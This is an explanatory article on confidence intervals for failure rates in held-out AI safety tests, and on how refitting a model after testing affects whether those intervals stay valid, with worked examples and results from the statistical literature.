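# Refitting an AI model after a held-out safety test: what happens to the reported error interval, and how release testing should deal with it

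## What does the error interval from a held-out test say, and about which model?

Developers build a machine-learning model by running a training procedure on a collection of examples, the training data. They measure how the finished model behaves on other inputs with a held-out test, a set of items kept out of training. In safety testing, the items are usually prompts, many of which the model should refuse. The main result is a failure rate, the share of items in a stated population on which the model behaves unacceptably. Because the test covers only a sample of that population, a careful developer reports the rate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the results that allows for chance variation in which items were sampled.

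Developers often keep working on a model after the test. Once they have the results, they may train it further, sometimes on the test items themselves, and release the retrained model. The published interval then describes a version that users never get. How much that matters depends on what the interval measured.

Testers hold items back to avoid overestimating how well a model will perform. Julian Faraway, a statistician at the University of Bath, explains in *Is data splitting good for you?* that analysts who judge a model on the data used to build it will be overoptimistic about its performance on new data. They can correct for this without a separate test set, but the corrections are imperfect, and an outsider who wants proof has reason to distrust them.

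### Twelve failures in 400 prompts

Suppose a developer has 2,000 prompts that ask a chatbot for dangerous help, each paired with an acceptable reply. The developer uses a random 1,600 for safety training and holds out the other 400. After training, the developer runs the 400 prompts through the model, and graders find 12 unacceptable replies. The observed failure rate is 12/400, or 3%.

The true failure rate, over every prompt of this kind that the developer might have collected, remains unknown. A different random 400 might have produced 9 failures, or 17. A standard way to turn the count into a range is the Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927. With $x$ for the number of failures, $n$ for the number of items and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

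$$\frac{x + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{x(n-x)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

For 12 failures in 400, the part before the ± sign is 12 + 1.92 = 13.92. The square root is 3.55, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 6.96. The divisor is 403.84. The 95% interval therefore runs from (13.92 − 6.96)/403.84 = 0.0172 to (13.92 + 6.96)/403.84 = 0.0517, or about 1.7% to 5.2%.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 400 prompts, it gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which would mean the model never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result reaches up to about 1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared the methods on tens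 of thousands of simulated tests with known true rates. On tests of 100 items, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it about as often as stated, even on much smaller tests, and the paper recommends them, or a Bayesian alternative, for pass/fail items.

That percentage is the coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. When coverage falls below the stated share, the interval is invalid. In the example, suppose the true failure rate is 4%. A random test of 400 prompts will then produce between 9 and 23 failures 94.6% of the time, and the Wilson interval from any count in that range contains 4%. With fewer than 9 failures or more than 23, the interval excludes 4%. The "95%" therefore describes the method over many tests, not the probability that this one interval, 1.7% to 5.2%, contains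 the true rate, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read it that way.

Even this much reporting is unusual. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo also points out that developers increasingly use a second language model to grade the replies, and that this judge can be wrong in a consistent direction, which no formula for sampling error will fix. If the judge in the example misses a quarter of the real failures, then the 12 it found mean there were actually 16, and the observed rate should be 4%. The interval does not account for this error. Arawjo recommends having people grade a small subset and correcting the result for the judge's measured bias. What follows assumes that the count of 12 is correct.

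### Three conditions for a valid interval

The interval has its stated coverage only if the developer fixed the model before scoring it, the test items had no influence on that model, and the items are a random sample from the population the claim is about.

A developer who chooses among several models after seeing their scores breaks the requirement of a fixed model, even without further training. Suppose five checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) each have a true failure rate of 4%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 400 prompts. Each checkpoint fails on 16 prompts on average, but the lowest of the five failure counts averages about 12. If the developer releases the checkpoint with the lowest count and reports its interval, that interval lies wholly below the true rate about one time in ten, compared with one in fifty for a single model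 chosen in advance.

Test items influence a model most obviously when they appear in its training data. Google DeepMind (2026) says it tested one of its Gemini models against confidential benchmarks with outside partners partly because prior exposure to the prompts can skew results. To handle this risk, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, divides the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark into 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official test prompts for each language. Developers can use the practice prompts to improve their systems, while MLCommons keeps the others hidden so that nobody tunes a system to the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is setting up a similar programme to run volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment.

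A test can also influence the next model through the developer's decisions. Suppose a developer reads the 12 failures, sees that most involve requests in the form of fiction, and adds refusals of such requests to the training data. The developer has then used the test to build the next model, even if no test prompt ever enters the training set. Faraway's rule is that an analyst gets "only one shot" with a test set. Some commercial software builds this rule into its interface. According to the help page *Unlock Holdout*, DataRobot reserves 20% of the data by default and locks the scores on it. The page advises users to unlock the scores only after making every decision about the model, because they can't be locked again.

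Safety tests probably meet the random-sample condition least well. A random 400 out of 2,000 prompts represents the collection of prompts from which those 2,000 came. If contractors wrote them all in English, the interval applies to English prompts written by contractors, not to what real users type in Hindi. Evaluators tend to confuse accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions with accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates the two. Intervals for the wider quantity are larger because they must allow for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. The range of 1.7% to 5.2% is of this wider kind. For the 400 prompts, the developer already knows that the model failed 12 times in that run.

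Random sampling also means that each item should be a separate draw. If the 400 prompts are really 40 scenarios in ten wordings each, a model that fails one wording will tend to fail the others for that scenario, so the test provides less evidence than 400 independent prompts would. Ignoring this can make the interval much too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, computed Wilson intervals as if all its trials were independent, then recomputed the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related trials. This widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1 across the estimates for individual models.

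### One fixed model

Under these conditions, the interval has a specific target, meaning the quantity it is meant to contain. In the example, the target is the failure rate of the model that the developer trained on the 1,600 prompts and then scored.

It is tempting to read the result more broadly, as a verdict on the developer's way of making models. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show why that is a different claim. They write $\hat{f}_n$ for the model that results from running a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ on $n$ examples, and $R_P(\hat{f}_n)$ for its average loss on new data from a population $P$. If a failure counts as 1 and an acceptable reply as 0, this loss is just the failure rate. The algorithm has a rate of its own, the average over all the training sets it might have received:

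$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_P(\hat{f}_n)\right]$$

If the developer repeated the whole exercise with ten fresh collections of 1,600 training prompts, it would get ten somewhat different models, with failure rates of perhaps 2.5%, 3.4%, 4.1% and so on. The algorithm's rate is the average over all such models, while a held-out test measures only the one that the developer scored. Luo and Barber find that measuring one fitted model is easy given enough held-out data, but that an analyst who can only run and observe a complex algorithm cannot draw reliable conclusions about its rate unless the available data is many times larger than $n$.

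For a release decision, the error of the specific model is more useful to know than the average error over training sets. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, remark that the first matters most to a practitioner about to deploy the model, while the second may interest a researcher comparing methods. However, an appendix to the preprint, *Cross-validation* (2021), explains that the error estimate from a held-out set, and its standard error, are valid only for the model trained on the training portion. Any further training produces another model with its own failure rate.

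### What developers do after the test

The developer with 12 failures in 400 could release the tested model unchanged, and the interval would then apply directly to the released model. But the 400 held-out prompts would never contribute to training. Faraway compares this to a customer who asks the dealer to drive a new car for 10,000 miles before delivery, and so learns that the car is sound but receives a used one. The released model would also still have the known failures. If users send a million prompts of this kind, a failure rate between 1.7% and 5.2% means roughly 17,000 to 52,000 unacceptable replies.

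Refitting avoids the waste. The developer runs the same training procedure again, now on all 2,000 prompts, and releases the result. More data usually gives a better model, and that expectation is the whole motive for the practice. Makers of automated machine-learning software offer it as a feature:

- DataRobot's *Model recommendation process* describes retraining the model it recommends for deployment on 100% of the data, with the settings carried over from the earlier version. Depending on the size of the dataset, some of the diagnostics that users see for the recommended model come from the version trained without the holdout.
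- NVIDIA's *refit_full* documents a setting in the Kumo prediction software that retrains the best model on the training, validation and holdout data together, so that the final model uses "as much and as recent data as possible". The setting is off by default.
- AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.refit_full*, from an open-source library, retrains on the training data plus the validation data, the portion normally reserved for choosing between models. For ordinary single models the manual promises a slight gain in accuracy. It also warns that without a separate check on test data the new model is "untested", and it suggests the original model's score as an estimate for users who have no other data.

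A developer who prints the old interval beside a refitted model is, in effect, following that last suggestion. Bates and colleagues prove that the interval is no longer valid for the refitted model, though they consider the shortfall too small to be a major worry in practice.

Fine-tuning on failures continues training the tested model, whereas refitting repeats the training from the beginning. The developer pairs the 12 prompts that drew unacceptable replies, or new prompts modelled on them, with acceptable replies, and trains the model further until it handles them properly. In refitting, the developer adds both the 388 prompts that the model passed and the 12 that it failed to the training data, with no special weight on either group. In fine-tuning on failures, the developer chooses the training data based on the test results, so good behaviour on those 12 prompts afterwards doesn't indicate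 the failure rate across the population.

Developers nonetheless have a strong reason to retrain a model on the failures that testing finds, and they do so. OpenAI said it updated the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with a newly trained model after its automated attack system found a new class of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or emails to hijack an agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains its agents against such attacks, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Attacks found by a search system are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but the same reason to retrain applies to failures from a held-out test. A developer who knows of 12 prompts that draw out dangerous instructions would have a hard time defending a decision to leave those failures unfixed to keep a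 confidence interval valid.

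## Why does refitting on the combined data invalidate the interval, and by how much?

The chatbot tested after training on 1,600 prompts and the one refitted on all 2,000 have different failure rates, partly because the refitted model had more data and partly because any change in the training data shifts a model's behaviour slightly in one direction or the other. The standard error that sets the interval's width accounts for neither effect, because it measures only the variation due to which 400 prompts were chosen for the test.

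Whether this matters in practice depends on how large the differences are compared with the random variation in the test result. Bates and colleagues calculate this for linear regression, where every quantity has a formula, and use simulations for other models.

### Three errors to keep apart

In linear regression, each data point has $p$ numerical features, collected in a vector $x$, and a response $y$ that the model should predict. The theory assumes that

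$$y_i = x_i^\top \theta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

so the response is a weighted sum of the features plus bell-curve (Gaussian) noise, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every point. Ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates the weights $\theta$ by making the squared prediction errors on the training data as small as possible. The loss on a new point is again the squared prediction error, rather than a 1 for failure and a 0 for success. The interval still comes from an average over test items, so the logic is the same.

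Write $(X, Y)$ for the features and responses of all $n$ data points, training and test parts together. Three quantities matter:

- $\text{Err}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on new data of the model fitted to the training part only. This is the tested model. (The original notation is $\text{Err}_{\tilde{X}\tilde{Y}}$.)
- $\text{Err}_{XY}$ is the average loss on new data of the model fitted to all $n$ points. This is the refitted model.
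- $\text{Err}$ is the average of $\text{Err}_{XY}$ over data sets of size $n$, the counterpart of Luo and Barber's rate for an algorithm.

The test score, written $\widehat{\text{Err}}$, is the average loss over the $m$ held-out points. It is an unbiased estimate of $\text{Err}_{\text{train}}$.

### Why the test score does not track the refitted model

One would expect a good test score to be good news about the refitted model, which has seen the same training data and more. Theorem 1 of *Cross-validation* rules this out for the Gaussian linear model. Given the features, the score and the refitted model's own error are statistically independent:

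$$\widehat{\text{Err}} \perp \text{Err}_{XY} \mid X$$

A model that predicts the average of its training responses for every case shows why. Suppose the true average is 10, and there are 80 training responses and 20 test responses. The test score depends on how much the test responses scatter around their own average and how far that average lies from the training average. The refitted model predicts the average of all 100 responses, which is 0.8 times the training average plus 0.2 times the test average.

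Two data sets with the same scatter can give the same test score but different refitted models. In one, the training average is 10.10 and the test average is 9.70, so the refitted model predicts 10.02 and is almost exactly right. In the other, the averages are 10.28 and 9.88, and the refitted model predicts 10.20. The scores are identical because the gap between the training and test averages is 0.40 in both. With Gaussian noise, this gap is independent of the combined average, so the analyst cannot tell from the score which refitted model they have.

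A tested model that is far off tends to score badly. But the test responses that cause the bad score also move the refitted average back towards the truth, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

The general proof has the same structure. The error of the refitted model depends on the data only through its fitted weights. The test score depends only on the residuals, the parts of the responses that the full fit leaves unexplained. This is because adding any weighted sum of the features to all the responses shifts the predictions by the same amount and leaves every test error unchanged. By a classical result, OLS weights and residuals are independent given the features when the noise is Gaussian.

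Bates and colleagues restate the theorem using a hypothetical second data set with the same features but fresh noise in the responses. An analyst estimating the error of the model fitted to the first data set has no reason to prefer the score from the first over the score from the second.

The score is still useful because it estimates $\text{Err}$, the average error over data sets. That is good enough if refitted models all have errors close to the average. The exact independence is also specific to OLS. For cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every item takes a turn in the test set, the correlation between estimate and error was larger under logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes, but still small. It reached 15% in one experiment with ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the weights close to zero.

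### What the standard error leaves out

The analyst computes the standard error from the spread of the losses $e_1, \dots, e_m$ on the test items:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}^2 = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(e_i - \widehat{\text{Err}}\right)^2$$

The preprint omits the factor $1/m$ from this formula, which must be a slip, since the propositions that follow hold only with it. For the chatbot's 12 failures in 400, the correct formula gives a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. The simple interval is 3% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3% to 4.7%. Without the factor $1/m$, the standard error would be 17 points.

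For a refitted model, the relevant quantity is the typical squared distance between the test score and the refitted model's error. Proposition 3 in *Cross-validation*, rearranged, breaks it into parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\widehat{\text{Err}} - \text{Err}_{XY})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\widehat{\text{SE}}^2\right] + \text{var}(\text{Err}_{\text{train}}) + \text{var}(\text{Err}_{XY}) + \left(\text{Err} - \mathbb{E}[\text{Err}_{\text{train}}]\right)^2 + O(1/n^2)$$

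The reported standard error covers only the test-sampling part, $\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{SE}}^2]$. It leaves out $\text{var}(\text{Err}_{\text{train}})$ and $\text{var}(\text{Err}_{XY})$, which measure how much the error of the tested model and the refitted model, respectively, varies from one training set to another. It also leaves out the squared gap in average error between models fitted to the smaller amount of data and models fitted to the larger amount. That gap is the benefit the developer hoped to get from refitting. The last term, $O(1/n^2)$, is a remainder that shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

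Proposition 2 gives the corresponding result for an interval meant to cover the average $\text{Err}$ instead. It has the same terms except $\text{var}(\text{Err}_{XY})$, because $\text{Err}$ is an average over data sets and doesn't vary with the data set.

Proposition 2 applies more widely than Proposition 3. Its proof uses only the standard rule for splitting a variance into two parts, so it holds for any training procedure tested on independent items, including those used for chatbots. The proof of Proposition 3 also uses Theorem 1, to drop a covariance term. For models that Theorem 1 doesn't cover, one would have to subtract twice the covariance between the test score and the refitted model's error. If the two rise and fall together, as seems likely when a modest amount of new data barely changes the model, the shortfall is smaller than the formula gives.

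More data does not always fix the problem. Bates and colleagues let $n$ and $p$ grow together in a fixed ratio, as when an analyst with a larger data set also measures more features. The test-sampling variance and the two variances that the standard error omits then all shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so their relative sizes stay the same. The squared gap approaches a constant if the test set remains a fixed share of the data. If instead the number of features stays fixed while $n$ grows, all the missing terms shrink faster than the test-sampling variance, and the problem fades.

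### A case worked through

If 100 data points with 20 independent Gaussian features and a noise variance of 1 are split into 80 for training and 20 for testing, the formulas in the proofs are enough to calculate every term.

The average error of an OLS model fitted to $n$ points is $\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p = 20$, this is $1 + 20/59 = 1.339$ for the tested model, which is fitted to 80 points, and $1 + 20/79 = 1.253$ for the refitted model, which is fitted to 100. The gap is 0.086, and its square is 0.007.

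The variance of a model's error from one data set to the next is, apart from a very small contribution from the features,

$$\frac{2\sigma^4\, p\,(n-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)(n-p-3)}$$

which comes to 0.016 for models fitted to 80 points and 0.008 for models fitted to 100.

The last source of variance is the test itself. The tested model's prediction errors on new points follow a bell curve with variance $\text{Err}_{\text{train}}$, so each squared error has variance $2\,\text{Err}_{\text{train}}^2$. The average of $\text{Err}_{\text{train}}^2$ is 1.81, so the mean of 20 squared errors has an average variance of $2 \times 1.81/20 = 0.181$.

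The missing terms add up to 0.016 + 0.008 + 0.007, or about 0.03, and raise the total from 0.181 to 0.212. The reported standard error is therefore about $\sqrt{0.181} = 0.425$ when it should be $\sqrt{0.212} = 0.461$, which makes it 8% too small. A 90% interval extends 1.645 reported standard errors to each side, but that is only 1.52 correct standard errors, so the interval contains the refitted model's error about 87% of the time.

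These numbers also explain why refitting does only mild damage to the interval, even though the theorem sounds drastic. The test score gives no information about how far above or below the average a refitted model's error is, but the standard deviation of those errors around the average is only 0.09, and the test's standard error is almost five times as large.

The same formulas give the results for other data sizes and splits. The percentages are calculated as if the test score followed a bell curve with a known standard error, to isolate the effect of refitting.

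| Data points | Features | Split | Standard error | Average gain from refitting | Interval wholly above true error | Interval wholly below true error | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80/20 | 0.425 | 0.086 | 8.8% | 4.1% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 90/10 | 0.579 | 0.037 | 6.2% | 4.8% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80/20 | 0.103 | 0.005 | 5.6% | 4.6% | 89.8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 80/20 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 16.9% | 1.6% | 81.5% |

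With ten times the data, the shortfall nearly disappears if the number of features stays at 20, but it grows if the number of features also rises tenfold. In the second case, the larger test set makes the interval much narrower, but the model trained on 800 points is still clearly worse than the one trained on 1,000, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. Correcting for that gap would bring coverage back up to about 88%, and the two missing variances would account for the rest of the shortfall. In a simulation of this kind, Bates and colleagues shifted the intervals to the correct centre, using knowledge that no real analyst has, and coverage still did not approach 90% as the data grew.

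Holding back 10 points instead of 20 also brings coverage closer to 90%, because the tested and refitted models are then more alike, but it makes the interval 36% wider.

### The direction of the misses

An interval can miss the true failure rate in two directions, with very different consequences for a safety claim. If the whole interval lies above the true rate, the developer overstates the danger and may delay a release or do unnecessary work. If it lies below, users get a model that fails more often than the developer's stated worst case.

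A 90% interval should fall entirely below the true error 5% of the time and entirely above it 5% of the time. In all four rows of the table, it falls below less often than that. The extra data makes the refitted model better on average than the tested one, so the old score tends to overstate the refitted model's error, and this more than offsets the interval being too narrow. A developer who used only the upper end of the interval, as a limit on the error, would be right slightly more often than the claimed 95%. This depends on refitting improving the model, which is reasonable to expect when the added items are a random sample and the procedure stays the same, but is not assured when training targets only the failures.

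The simulations in *Cross-validation* are less reassuring at first sight. They all use 90% intervals and an 80/20 split, and count how often the interval misses the error of the refitted model:

| Data and model | Test items | Interval too high | Interval too low | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features, lowest possible error 33% | 20 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Logistic regression, 20 features, lowest possible error 23% | 20 | 16% | 4% | 20% |
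| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 features, 90 points | 18 | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 features, 200 points | 40 | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Sparse linear regression, 500 features, 50 points | 10 | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| Sparse linear regression, 500 features, 100 points | 20 | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Crime rates of US communities, 50 points | 10 | 1% | 33% | 34% |
| Crime rates of US communities, 100 points | 20 | 1% | 24% | 25% |
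| Crop type from radar images, 50 points | 10 | 4% | 31% | 35% |
| Crop type from radar images, 100 points | 20 | 4% | 15% | 19% |

"Sparse" models set most of their weights to zero. The last four rows use real data. The experimenters repeatedly drew small samples from these data and measured each model's true error on the many remaining cases.

In the second row, most of the misses are on the pessimistic side, which fits the theory. The tested models had an average error of 33.3%, against 28.7% for the refitted ones, because 20 extra data points help a lot when a model has 20 weights and only 80 points to learn them from. In the first row, refitting reduced the average error by only one percentage point, and the misses are almost evenly divided.

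The real data sets show the opposite pattern, with up to a third of the intervals too low. Refitting is very unlikely to be the cause, because on the crop data with 50 points, the average test error was 10.8% and the average error of the refitted models was 10.6%. But a model that errs 10.6% of the time has a 33% chance of making no mistakes on ten test items. For zero errors in ten, the formula that Bates and colleagues used gives an interval from 0% to 6.6%, which excludes the true error. These perfect scores alone account for about as many misses as they recorded. With 20 test items, the chance of a perfect score falls to 14%, and the recorded share of intervals that were too low falls to 15%. A 90% Wilson interval for zero errors in ten extends to 21% and would have contained the true error.

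Something similar probably happened with the crime data, where the loss is a squared error. A sample of ten will often include none of the rare, very large errors, which makes both the average and its standard error too small. Bates and colleagues attribute the poor coverage on the real data to sample size.

These tables don't show how much harm refitting does, because they don't include results for the same intervals judged against the tested model. The accompanying text says only in general terms that, without refitting, coverage was fairly accurate in the classification examples and worse in the regression ones. A safety tester should still take the low misses seriously, since they came from rare failures in a small test, and safety failures are usually rare. Skipping the refit would not have helped, so the remedy is a larger test and a better interval formula.

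### From "should not refit" to "not a cause for practical concern"

Different versions of *Cross-validation* support opposite advice on refitting. The abstract of the April 2021 preprint warned that one "should not re-fit the model on the combined data" because doing so invalidates the intervals. The body agreed, concluding that splitting the data solves the analyst's problem only without refitting. But it added that permanently giving up part of the data would probably be too great a loss with fewer than about a thousand samples.

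A July 2022 revision moved the result to an appendix and softened its wording. The mathematics stayed the same, but the revision described the standard error as "slightly too small" rather than "too small", and the authors added that the bias was "not a major worry in practice". They also pointed out that the usual cross-validation intervals do much worse. In the simulation with 90 points and 1,000 features, those intervals missed 28% of the time, compared with 16% for a single split followed by refitting, though the single-split intervals were more than twice as wide.

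The abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Cross-validation* still advises against refitting, but Section 3.4 says that refitting can make the intervals slightly too small, even with unlimited data, and that this is "not a cause for practical concern". The advice in the abstract may be left over from the first version.

The abstract is correct about validity. The propositions show that coverage falls below 90% for the refitted model, so a developer should not present the old interval as a 90% interval for that model. Refitting can still be worthwhile. In the worked case, noise keeps any model's error from falling below 1, and refitting cuts the error above that minimum from 0.339 to 0.253, or by about a quarter. Few developers would forgo that reduction to keep three percentage points of coverage.

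Section 3.4 is the better guide to the size of the effect in similar circumstances. This judgement rests mainly on simulations with simple statistical models, in which the test items were a random part of the data and the analyst reran the same procedure on all the data. The theory behind it also requires more data points than features. A large language model has far more adjustable weights than its developer has safety prompts, so no row of the worked table applies to it.

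### A larger comparison of intervals

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) provide much broader evidence in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They compared 13 ways of computing such intervals on 19 prediction problems with tabular data. For each setting, they generally drew 500 separate data sets of up to 10,000 points each, and they measured each model's true error on another 100,000 points. They assumed that practitioners will use all their data for the final model, so they mainly asked how often an interval contains the error of the refitted model.

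A single train-test split performed better than its reputation suggests. With 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell short by about four percentage points on average, the best result among the six splits tested. The intervals were clearly wider than those from methods that repeat the split many times.

With only two thirds of the data in training, coverage got worse as the data sets grew for decision trees, which classify cases by a sequence of yes/no questions, and for random forests, which average many such trees. Both kept improving with more data, so the model trained on two thirds remained noticeably worse than the refitted one while the interval around its score shrank. Linear models, which stop improving sooner, were less affected. When Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues checked the same intervals against the tested model's error, coverage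 remained stable, as in the last row of the worked table. This confirms that the intervals were sound for the tested model.

The study is also relevant to Theorem 1. If refitted models differed much from one another, an interval would contain the average error $\text{Err}$ noticeably more often than the error of the individual model. In the benchmark, the two coverage figures were very similar for every method. The main practical problem therefore seems to be the difference in training set size, while the interval's inability to reflect the error of an individual refitted model seems minor. However, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues warn that the two errors can differ substantially for flexible learners with many features.

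For larger data sets, they recommend repeating the split and the training at least 25 times, though they consider a single split increasingly reasonable as the data grows. Developers of language models could seldom afford to repeat the training that many times. The study also has no results for a single split on neural networks, because it tested them only with the three best-performing repeated methods and only at 5,000 data points. All the methods failed on three data sets with features such as extreme outliers, and the main results exclude those data sets.

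Training the same neural network twice on the same data can give two different models, and none of the 13 methods formally includes this source of variation. It is not known how much the chatbot's failure rate varies between training runs. The test's standard error was 0.85 percentage points. Suppose that refitting brings no average improvement and that, as in Theorem 1, the test score is unrelated to the refitted model's failure rate. If the failure rates of retrained chatbots have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a nominal 95% interval covers the refitted model's rate about 94.7% of the time. Coverage falls to about 92% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and about 87% with 0.5 points.

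## Can the old test result be carried over to the new model without a new test?

The old interval loses little coverage if retrained chatbots all fail at nearly the same rate, but it loses a lot if their failure rates vary widely. A developer who wants to keep using the old result therefore has to argue that the new model behaves like the tested one, or at least no worse. Statisticians and reliability engineers have developed several such arguments, but each depends on knowledge that developers of language models mostly lack.

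### From one model to the training procedure

Luo and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, it is close to impossible to show that a training procedure reliably produces safe models. If a developer could show this, it could release any model from that procedure, including the refitted one.

They imagine an analyst with $N$ data points who wants to show that a procedure $\mathcal{A}$, given $n$ training points, has an average failure rate $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})$ below some limit $\tau$. The analyst may run the procedure as often as they like, even on invented data, but can't look inside it. The analyst's method has to be safe for every procedure and every population: if the true average is $\tau$ or more, the probability of wrongly approving the procedure must not exceed $\alpha$. Theorem 2 limits how often such an analyst can approve a procedure that deserves it:

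$$\Pr(\text{approve}) \le \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tilde\tau - R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})}{R_P^{\max} - \tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

Here $R_P^{\max}$ is the failure rate of the worst possible model, which is 1 for a chatbot that always misbehaves. The value $\tilde\tau = \tau\left(1 + \frac{1/\alpha - 1}{N}\right)$ is slightly above $\tau$.

The chatbot developer has $N = 2{,}000$ prompts and trains on $n = 1{,}600$, so the exponent is 1.25. Suppose the limit is 5%, $\alpha$ is 5%, and the procedure's models never fail. The analyst will still approve the procedure at most 5.3% of the time, which is barely better than ignoring the data and approving procedures at random 5% of the time.

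This number comes from a hypothetical procedure that produces a perfect model unless its training data contains a certain rare kind of prompt, in which case the model always fails. If about one prompt in 31,000 is of this kind, 5% of training sets of 1,600 prompts contain at least one, so the procedure's average failure rate is 5% and the analyst must almost never approve it. But 94% of collections of 2,000 prompts contain none, and with those the analyst sees the same results as with a perfect procedure. To keep wrong approvals at 5% overall, the analyst can approve the procedure for at most 0.05/0.938, or 5.3%, of the collections that look perfect.

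The benefit of more data depends on how large the full dataset is relative to $n$. Luo and Barber show that a very simple method is nearly the best available. It splits the data into batches of $n + 1$, trains a model on $n$ points from each batch, and tests it on the remaining one. If 59 chatbots trained this way each pass their single test prompt, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the procedure's average failure rate is below 5%. This takes 59 training runs and about 94,000 prompts. To make the same claim about the failure rate of one finished chatbot, the developer needs only 59 fresh prompts without a failure. For losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, no amount of data helps (Theorem 1).

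### When stability helps

The invented procedure is a strange one, and a developer might reasonably reply that real training doesn't react so violently to a single prompt. Statisticians call this property algorithmic stability: the training procedure gives nearly the same model when a few data points change. Luo and Barber measure it by leaving out one training point at a time:

$$\beta_1 = \max_{j}\ \mathbb{E}\left|\ell(\hat f_n) - \ell(\hat f_n^{-j})\right|$$

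where $\ell(\hat f_n)$ is the loss on a new data point of the model trained on all $n$ points, and $\ell(\hat f_n^{-j})$ is the loss of the model trained without point $j$. If a failure counts as 1, $\beta_1$ is the probability that removing one training prompt changes whether the chatbot fails on a new prompt.

Theorem 4 gives exactly the same limit as before even if the analyst may assume moderate stability, meaning only that $\beta_1$ is at most $2/n$, which is 1 in 800 for the chatbot. The invented procedure easily meets this condition, because removing a prompt matters only if it is the single bad one in the training set, which has a probability of about 1 in 33,000.

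Much stronger stability does solve the problem. For procedures without random elements, Luo and Barber show that the average distance between one model's failure rate and the procedure's rate is at most $2n\beta_1$. For this bound to be within half a percentage point, $\beta_1$ has to be 1 in 640,000 or less. But then the fitted models hardly differ, so testing one in effect tests them all.

The same reasoning limits how much the failure rate can differ between the tested chatbot and the refitted one. Adding the 400 held-out prompts one at a time changes the failure rate by at most $\beta_1$ per prompt on average, provided the procedure is equally stable at every training set size from 1,600 to 2,000. If $\beta_1$ is 1 in 640,000, the total change is at most 0.06 percentage points, so the old interval applies to the refitted chatbot almost unchanged. If $\beta_1$ is 1 in 800, the limit is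 50 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

Nobody can look up $\beta_1$ for a language model. Mathematicians have proved stability for simple methods such as ridge regression, and for methods that average many models trained on resampled data. Experiments are a poor substitute for a proof. Luo and Barber note that Kim and Barber found in 2023 that it is hard to establish a procedure's stability just by running it.

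### Measuring the missing uncertainty by retraining

A developer could instead accept that refitted models vary and widen the interval to allow for it. *Cross-validation* proposes a way to measure how much wider it should be, called nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the data at random into ten equal parts, or folds, and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine folds to get an error estimate.
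3. Train a model on all nine folds and measure its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the estimate and that average, then subtract the sampling variance of the average.
5. Repeat this for each fold and for 200 random divisions, and average the results.

The subtraction is necessary because the fold set aside is itself a small, noisy test. With $\widehat{\text{Err}}$ for the cross-validation estimate, $\bar e$ for the average loss on the fold set aside and $\text{Err}_{\text{nine}}$ for the true error of the model trained on nine folds,

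$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\widehat{\text{Err}} - \text{Err}_{\text{nine}})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\widehat{\text{Err}} - \bar e)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e - \text{Err}_{\text{nine}})^2\right]$$

The analyst can estimate both terms on the right, which gives the typical squared distance between an estimate and the true error of a model trained on all the data it had. The usual standard error understates this distance. After a small adjustment for the amount of data, the square root of the squared distance replaces the standard error in the interval. The analyst also shifts the centre of the interval, because the models inside the procedure had less data than the final one.

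The resulting interval is meant for the refitted model, and it worked fairly well in simulations. With 90 points and 1,000 features, 90% intervals missed 13% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary cross-validation. On the crime data with 50 communities, the miss rate fell from 24% to 14%, although the intervals became almost three times as wide. These results are for particular data sets and come with no guarantee for every procedure, so they don't contradict Luo and Barber.

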